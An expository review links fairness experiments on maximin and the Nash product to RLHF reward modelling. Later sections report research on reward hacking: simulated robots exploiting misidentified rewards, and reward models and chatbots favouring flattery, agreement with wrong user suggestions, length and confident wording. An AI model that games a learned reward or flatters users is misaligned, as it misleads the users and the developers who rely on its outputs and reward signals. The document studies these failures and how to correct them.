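In *Rawlsian maximin rule operates as a common cognitive anchor in distributive justice and risky decisions* (2016), Kameda and colleagues recorded which payoffs people looked at before dividing money among three strangers. According to Ueshima and Kameda, participants paid most attention to the minimum payoff, whether their choices favoured the minimum, equality or the total.

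This is good evidence that people find the minimum important to know. But people who chose the higher total had also looked at the minimum, so looking at a payoff does not show that it decided the choice. Someone who wants a high total may check that the lowest payoff is not disastrous and then ignore it.

The same participants chose lotteries for themselves. *Economics of the community mechanism* reports that participants who chose maximin for strangers tended to choose the lottery with the best worst outcome, while those who preferred a high total took more risk for more money. When participants attended to the lowest payoff, brain scans showed activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to taking another person's perspective. Kameda and colleagues suggest that people imagine themselves in each position. If so, some apparent concern for the worst-off may be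 caution about risk applied to other people.

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) compared aversion to personal risk with aversion to inequality in a UK sample of 300 people that matched the population by age, sex and party. Participants chose between a guaranteed life situation and a gamble for themselves, in a medical setting. They also chose between societies with different spreads of life satisfaction, without knowing which place they would occupy. Most were cautious in both settings, but they avoided inequality more strongly than personal risk.

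The extra caution suggests that risk does not fully explain the choices, though the medical and social settings differ in more than the presence of other people. The study does not separate maximin from a dislike of inequality. Cooper and colleagues fitted curves that give less value to each extra point of life satisfaction, and they took a society's value to be the average of its members' values on the curve. If such a curve keeps rising, a gain to the worst-off counts for more than the same gain to someone better off, but a gain to anyone is still an improvement.

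Studies of fast and slow thinking complicate the claim that concern for the minimum comes first. Capraro, Corgnet, Espín and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, found in the United States and India that intuition favours egalitarian and spiteful choices, while deliberation favours a high total. People therefore seem to compare shares first. Their participants cared about their own position, whereas Ueshima and Kameda's students divided money among strangers and had no position of their own to consider. This difference alone may explain the conflicting results.

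### Summing utilities or multiplying them

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked which of two rules people prefer when groups want different things. One adds up the groups' utilities, as maxsum does. The other, the *Nash product*, multiplies them. Participants judged which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. One question offered savings on a medical visit, in dollars:

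| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Other questions concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. The researchers ran four conditions with 102 participants in each, and collected 216 answers per condition to questions where the rules disagreed. When participants saw only the numbers, 54 per cent of answers matched the product rule and 17 per cent matched the sum rule. With charts, 67 to 76 per cent matched the product rule, even when the chart made the sum easier to see.

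The answers given without charts are hard to trust. Twenty-nine per cent went to a proposal that neither rule favoured. When the two rules agreed, only 42 per cent of answers matched them, and guessing would have matched 33 per cent of the time. The charts therefore seem to have helped people understand the question.

What the product measures is less obvious. Write $u_i$ for the utility of group $i$, $s_i$ for its share of the total and $n$ for the number of groups. Then

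$$\log \prod_i u_i = n \log\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big) + \log \prod_i s_i$$

The first term on the right rises with the total and the second with equality of shares, so choosing by the product is the same as giving those two objectives fixed weights. The product still rises whenever someone gains and no one loses, so it ranks (5, 9), with a product of 45, above (4, 4), with a product of 16.

The main set of questions cannot distinguish a preference for the highest product of utilities from maximin or a preference for equality. All its utilities were 1, 51 or 101, so the sum and the product can strictly disagree only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the remaining group 1. In such a question, the proposal with the highest product is always perfectly equal and has the highest minimum. A participant could therefore choose it just to protect the worst-off group.

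Moore and colleagues compared the product with maximin and with a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. They report that people preferred the product wherever it disagreed with either. But with utilities of 1, 51 and 101, a proposal with a higher minimum always has a higher product, so the product can conflict with maximin only when the minimums are tied. Their other set of questions drew utilities from the whole range between 1 and 101, which allows the two rules to favour different proposals. For example, maximin favours (20, 20, 20) over (15, 60, 60), while the product favours (15, 60, 60).

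The product also depends on where zero lies. Suppose that everyone in the table already has a benefit of 50, and that people judge the final amounts instead of the gains. Proposal two becomes (51, 151, 151), with a product of about 1.16 million, and proposal three becomes (101, 101, 101), with a product of about 1.03 million. Proposal two now has the higher product, but the sum, the minimum and the gaps between groups rank the proposals as before. Repeating the questions with different starting points would therefore help show whether people are choosing by the product or by one of the objectives that resemble it.

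### Options, subjects and framing

The table compares how much participants' choices changed when researchers varied one aspect of an experiment. The comparisons are rough because the studies measured different choices.

| Change | Choice | Share before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total moves away from the maximin option (Berlin, games F and E) | Maximin option | 84% to 37% |
| Numbers describe tastes instead of needs | Maximin option | 82% to 28% |
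| Other students instead of economics students (Munich, game P) | Most equal option | 28% to 54% |
| Chooser knows their role in advance (Berlin, game P) | Highest total | 60% to 50% |

Changing the options and the description shifted choices by about 50 percentage points, roughly twice the difference between fields of study. So two experiments on the same kind of people can lead to opposite conclusions just because the option that gives the worst-off person the most has the higher total in one experiment and the lower total in the other.

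In the Berlin games where the total conflicted with equality or the minimum, people did not consistently help person 3 less often when helping cost person 1 more. The share who chose to help was 37 per cent when person 1 lost 1.7 marks for each mark person 3 gained, 53 and 33 per cent when the loss was 3 marks, and 43 and 37 per cent when it was 4. With 30 people in most games, each share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so only a large effect of cost would have been visible.

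Among personal characteristics, field of study has the largest measured effect, but researchers disagree about its cause. Fehr and colleagues estimate that economists are about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal division and that women are about 10 points more likely to, with each estimate controlling for the other characteristic. Linda Kamas and Anne Preston also found differences between fields in ten three-person games. Engelmann and Strobel attribute most of these differences to gender, because the economics students in that study were mainly men. In those games, 38 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men made choices consistent with inequality aversion.

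Political views seem to matter little to these choices. Fehr and colleagues found no relationship between their Zurich participants' choices and their positions on a left-right scale. Cooper and colleagues found none in Britain twenty years later. People who disagree about taxes may still agree about how to divide a small sum among strangers. Their disagreement may be over who deserves what, or over how taxes affect the total.

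Experimental procedure has smaller and less reliable effects. Most of the Berlin students chose before they knew which of the three people they would be, which may have made them think about every position. In two control experiments, students who knew their role chose the highest total a sixth less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In Bolton and Ockenfels's voting experiments, people accepted unequal but efficient divisions more readily when they voted before learning their roles, perhaps because a fair draw makes an unequal result easier to accept.

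Fehr and colleagues also had economics students play the ultimatum game first, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The share of students who then chose the highest total fell by 25 percentage points in game Ey and 15 in game P. The researchers think the game led students to see each other as opponents. Engelmann and Strobel reply that it may have reminded students of equality instead, and report that Martin von der Twer could not reproduce the effect with a similar game.

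## Preference data used to train AI systems

Chatbot developers also infer objectives from choices, on a much larger scale than any fairness experiment. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

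### Features that nobody listed

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to fit a reward model. It uses the softmax choice model for two options, with the scale fixed at 1 and the weighted sum of objectives replaced by $r(x, y)$, the score of answer $y$ to request $x$. Researchers in this field usually call this the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting adjusts $r$ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the other, the model gives that choice a probability of 88 per cent. If it scores 2 points less, the probability is only 12 per cent, and fitting will adjust the two scores to raise that probability.

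Reward models differ from the drink study in $r$. Gates and colleagues specified four objectives and estimated a weight for each. In a reward model, a large neural network turns the request and the answer into a long list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Training adjusts both the weights and the network, so the features are also learned, and most of them have no name. Developers work this way because people can usually recognise a good answer, but nobody can write down in full what makes it good.

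An analyst who has listed maximin and equality as candidate objectives can calculate how correlated they are, but the designer of a reward model may never have thought of the objective that correlates with the intended one. For example, if the more thorough answer in each pair is usually also the longer one, a reward model that scores answers by thoroughness, by length or by any mixture of the two will predict people's choices about equally well.

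### A controlled demonstration with robots

The problem is easiest to see where the true objective is known. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They used each simulator's true reward to label which of two movements was better, fitted a reward model to 52,326 of these comparisons, and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between new movements. They then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

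| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front of the face. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward fell with the absolute distance $|d|$, but the learned reward fell with $d$. The two rewards are identical while the spoon is in front of the mouth. At 10 centimetres behind it, the true reward gives a penalty of 10 but the learned reward gives a bonus of 10, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

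In the reaching task, the better movements in the training data happened to involve slightly faster rotation. The robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun much faster than in any of the compared movements. Tien and colleagues checked that the training had not failed. The spinning robot scored 45.0 on the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the properly trained robot, even though its true score was lower (−42.7 compared with −5.6).

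In the robot reaching task, the comparisons weakly favoured the right reward over the wrong one. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds, made the robot perform far better and slightly raised accuracy on new comparisons. But accuracy was a poor guide to which reward models were safe to optimize. In experiments with simulated people who made errors, some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent accuracy trained on less data.

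Omitting a relevant variable from a reward model also caused problems, as omitting an objective from a choice model does. A feeding robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when its reward model received information about the food, and 4 per cent when it did not. Without that information, the reward model gave extra weight to the distance between spoon and mouth and to irrelevant arm positions, so the robot delivered the spoon but spilled the food.

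*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the same failure in small grid worlds. In three of the six tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples whenever the agent moves. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there also lets the water settle, so reaching the goal and keeping the water still are hard to tell apart. The researchers ran each experiment five times from different random starting points. The methods differed mainly in how often a run ended up rewarding the wrong goal.

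On a task with lava to avoid, the standard method averaged 8.7 points, with a standard deviation of 12.8 because some runs went well and others failed. Choosing each comparison by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues recommend, averaged 13.3 points with a standard deviation of 8.4. Chen and colleagues' method also uses information gain to decide which behaviour to ask about next, but it places each behaviour in a complete ranking. It averaged 17.7 points with a standard deviation of 2.0, though Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for the improvement as not particularly strong. Every method did badly on one of the six tasks, and the ranking may be sensitive to mistakes by the people who supply it.

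### Length, confidence and agreement in language reward models

Written answers have no true reward to check against, but researchers can change one attribute of an answer without changing whether it is correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models this way, including the one that led a public leaderboard at the time.

The test for length used school maths problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect answers 184, and padded versions of the correct answers 477. A reward model that responds only to correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. The oldest of the five models, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at the ordinary lengths but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. The developers of several newer models had curated the training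 data to remove a preference for long answers, and these models erred in the other direction, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one.

When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt.

Fein and colleagues measured agreement by adding the user's own suggestion to the question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so ideally it would always favour agreeing with a right suggestion and never with a wrong one.

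| Reward model | Agreed with wrong suggestion | Agreed with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The AllenAI model has the best score in the right-hand column and nearly the worst in the middle one. Testing it only with users who were right would have revealed almost no problems.

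The position of the correct option in a list also affected all five models, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent. Scores, too, correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

### Statistical controls and edited pairs

The simplest remedy is to estimate how the score varies with length and subtract the effect. Huang and colleagues do this by fitting a smooth curve of score against length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested their method on the same five reward models, using AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by this measure the method appears to work.

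But that correlation pools answers to different requests, so it has the same flaw as a correlation that pools drinks from different questions. Among answers to the same request, the four newer models all had negative correlations after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school maths problems, all five models had positive correlations after the correction, and the four newer models had stronger ones than before. For one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers gave a correct maths answer 3.6 percentage points less often after the correction.

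Fein and colleagues use edited pairs to correct the model from the inside. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the network produces for an answer. They average $h$ over the padded answers and over the concise ones, take the difference, and rescale it to a length of 1 to get a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every answer before scoring it:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\, p$$

With a direction built from AlpacaEval answers, the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same request fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 generated answers to each maths problem gave a correct answer 62.8 per cent of the time, up from 62.1. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

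Removing a direction also removes anything useful that lies along it. Fein and colleagues tried to make reward models favour confident wording only when the answer was right. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the model's preference for confident wording and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, where the correlation was higher to begin with, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, and removal at half strength left it almost unchanged.

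The method failed for agreement because it could not make the reward models reject wrong suggestions without also making them reject right ones or causing other harm. This is understandable, because agreement is evidence of correctness when users are often right. If users' suggestions are correct 80 per cent of the time, an annotator who cares only about correctness will favour the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that can't identify the correct answer will best predict this annotator's choices by giving agreement a bonus of 1.4 points. Removing the bonus makes the model's predictions worse, even though the bonus rewards flattery whenever the user is wrong.

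Edited pairs can differ in more than the intended attribute. Padding an answer from 171 words to 477 also changes its rhythm, repetition and perhaps clarity, so a direction meant to represent length may also represent some of these. The direction may not transfer to other kinds of request either, which is why Fein and colleagues built a new one for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from maths.

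### Causal reward modelling

A third group of remedies aims to separate, during training, the features that cause people's preferences from those that merely accompany them, so that the reward model scores answers using only the causes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that this made scores much less sensitive to length in maths answers and to agreement in conversation.

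Researchers usually test such methods by planting a false cue. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers more often than incorrect ones in the training data. When that association changed in the test data, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47 per cent, slightly below the 49 per cent achieved by random scores. With a different planted cue, it fell to 31 per cent. The paper's own method remained much more accurate. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added flattering phrases to part of a real preference dataset and tested the resulting models on answers that were flattering but wrong. The ordinary reward model also tended to be the least accurate on natural examples, especially when much of the training data contained flattery.

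A planted phrase is much easier to isolate than the agreement that Fein and colleagues measured, which runs through an answer's content. But if every correct answer in the data began with the phrase and no incorrect answer did, no training method could determine from the comparisons alone whether people wanted correctness or the phrase. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that preference data alone do not fully determine which features are causal. Identifying those features requires something more, such as an experiment that changes one feature, a set of trusted labels, or an assumption that the causal relationship stays the same across datasets while the accidental ones vary.

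### Why optimization exposes what test data hide

A held-out test asks whether the reward model ranks typical answers correctly. Training a chatbot against the reward model searches for the answers with the highest scores, which may not be typical at all. In the usual method, a penalty discourages the chatbot from moving far from its starting point $\pi_0$. If training succeeds completely, the chatbot gives answer $y$ with a probability of

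$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\bigl(\beta\, r(x,y)\bigr)$$

This is again a softmax, weighted by how likely each answer was at the start. The scale $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10 points more than the others, which all score the same. About 0.2 per cent of random pairs of answers would include such an answer, so the flaw could lower the accuracy measured on random pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. But after training with a scale of 1, the chatbot would give an answer that exploits the flaw 96 per cent of the time.

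Two objectives that agree on 99.8 per cent of test pairs can therefore lead to very different chatbots. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the growth of flattery to an association between agreement and approval, which the reward model learns from the data and training then amplifies. A higher test score doesn't guarantee a better chatbot either. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the best score on a standard benchmark produced the weakest chatbot.

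Whether keeping a system close to familiar behaviour works as a safeguard depends on how developers enforce it. Tien and colleagues penalised robots for leaving the range of the training data, using a second network to detect departures. The robots did even worse, because they could now exploit errors in that network too.

Removing one known bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted up to 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens (word fragments) it contained.

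| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change in both. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same throughout, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have seen no problem.

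Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The penalty on tokens may also explain it more directly. Expressing doubt and working through a problem both use tokens, so the penalty discourages both even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. The experiment shows that the correction did harm, but not how much of the harm came from the reward model's other biases.

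They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a genuine correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. In a simplified version of their argument, a reward model gives equal weight to length and confidence, and a correction removes the weight on length. Both features follow bell curves among the starting chatbot's answers, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. With weights and a scale of 1, training raises average confidence by $1 + \rho$ before the correction and by 1 after it. If $\rho$ is 0, the correction doesn't change the increase in confidence. If confident answers tend to be shorter, with $\rho$ at −0.5, the correction doubles the increase from 0.5 to 1. The test gives the same results in both cases because it uses the same fixed set of answers.

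Such correlations occur in chatbots' answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a personal conflict online. Other readers had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the request. A length penalty might therefore also encourage flattery, although their training experiment found no significant change in it.

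They recommend testing a correction by optimizing against the corrected reward model, starting from at least two chatbots of different origins, and measuring length, confidence and agreement as well as quality. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. Even the full procedure covers only the features someone has thought to measure, so it can miss others, just as a fairness study can miss an objective that isn't on its list.

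### One score for people who disagree

These problems would arise even if one annotator had made every choice. Real datasets pool many people's choices, and a reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone. When no set of scores can reproduce the pooled choices, fitting returns the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the pooled choices, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

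Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted reward model ranks answers by how often they would win against a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If each answer is an equally likely rival, B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with the other two, A wins 60 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The reward model puts B first, even though most people prefer A to B. Without C among the candidates, it would put A first. The learned objective therefore depends on which answers the developers collected, as well as on what people want.

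### What one comparison per person leaves out

Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a utility of 2 for everybody, and another has a utility of 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. The average is 2 either way, so maxsum ranks them equally. Maximin and the product of utilities both rank the first answer higher. If each person compares the two answers once, they split evenly. But they would also split evenly if everyone were indifferent and chose at random, in which case neither answer would leave anyone worse off.

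When choices split 50–50, giving each person a second comparison of the same kind would help distinguish indifference from strong opposite preferences. People who are indifferent and choose at random will pick the same kind of answer in both comparisons half the time, while people with strong preferences will nearly always do so, whichever kind they favour. The totals for each comparison are 50–50 either way, so the difference appears only if the dataset records which choices came from the same person, and preference datasets often don't.

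Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how much a few comparisons per person can reveal. They represent each person by a list of weights $\theta$ on an answer's features. Suppose the features are directness and warmth. In one population, half the people like directness and half dislike it, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, people are divided in the same way over warmth and don't care about directness. Each person answers two questions:

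| First option compared with second | Divided over directness | Divided over warmth |
|---|---|---|
| More direct and warmer | 50% choose it | 50% choose it |
| More direct but less warm | 50% choose it | 50% choose it |
| Same person chooses the first option both times or neither time | 100% | 0% |

If each person makes only one comparison, both populations split evenly on every possible question, so the two look identical no matter how many people answer. Yet a very direct answer would divide the first population and leave the second indifferent.

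The cause is missing information about individuals, not correlated objectives. The populations will look the same even if directness and warmth are unrelated. By contrast, if every warm answer in the data were also long, a second comparison per person would not reveal whether people wanted warmth or length, because that would require an answer that is warm and short.

Ge and colleagues' formulas show what each kind of data provides. Let $q$ be the difference in features between the two answers in a question, rescaled to a length of 1, and let $Q_1(q)$ be the share of people who choose the first. Let $Q_2(q, q')$ be the share who choose the first answer in both of two questions. Averaging over questions chosen evenly from all directions gives

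$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[Q_1(q)\, q\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^{\top}] = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q,q'}\bigl[Q_2(q,q')\, q\, q'^{\top}\bigr]$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of features. The first average is enough to find the answer with the highest mean utility. The second also gives the variance of people's utilities for any answer, so it allows an objective such as the mean minus a penalty for spread.

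Two comparisons per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per person determines the average of any product of an odd number of weights. A product of an even number of weights can be split into two products that each have an odd number, and two answers from the same person determine the average of the whole product. Recovering the finer details of the distribution takes more people if each answers two comparisons than if each answers more.

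These results rest on several conditions:

- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of the answer's features.
- Everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more than anyone else in total.
- The researchers can find a pair of answers that differ in any direction they choose.
- The dataset links the two answers from each person, and a large number of people take part.

The main proofs also assume that people choose without error, but Ge and colleagues extend the results to softmax choosers. A single question per person is enough if it asks whether the preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong". Researchers must then control both the size and the direction of the difference between the answers.

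The second condition matters because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, without such assumptions one comparison per person may not even identify the answer with the highest total value across people. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer by 0.1 and 40 per cent prefer the other by 1, the first answer wins the vote even though the second has the higher total. Ge and colleagues can infer these strengths because they assume that someone who cares little about one feature must care more about another, and that other questions will reveal this.

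Asking people to choose the best of three answers is another way to learn about disagreement. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally popular, so every pair splits evenly. If people's liking for each answer is independent of their liking for the others, each will be the favourite of a third of them. If people who like A almost always like B to the same degree, C will be the favourite of about half, and A and B of about a quarter each. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves that best-of-three choices determine all such correlations, under two assumptions. The first is that people's utilities follow a joint bell curve. The second is that, when each answer's utility is measured relative to the average answer, the only exact relationship among the utilities is that they sum to zero.

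The proof requires only one best-of-three choice from each person, but it fixes the overall size of the utilities by convention. Researchers can therefore learn from such data that people are more divided over A and C than over A and B, but not whether they care much about any of them. With only one choice per person, researchers also can't tell whether people disagree with each other or would each answer differently on another day. To find out, they would have to ask the same people again.
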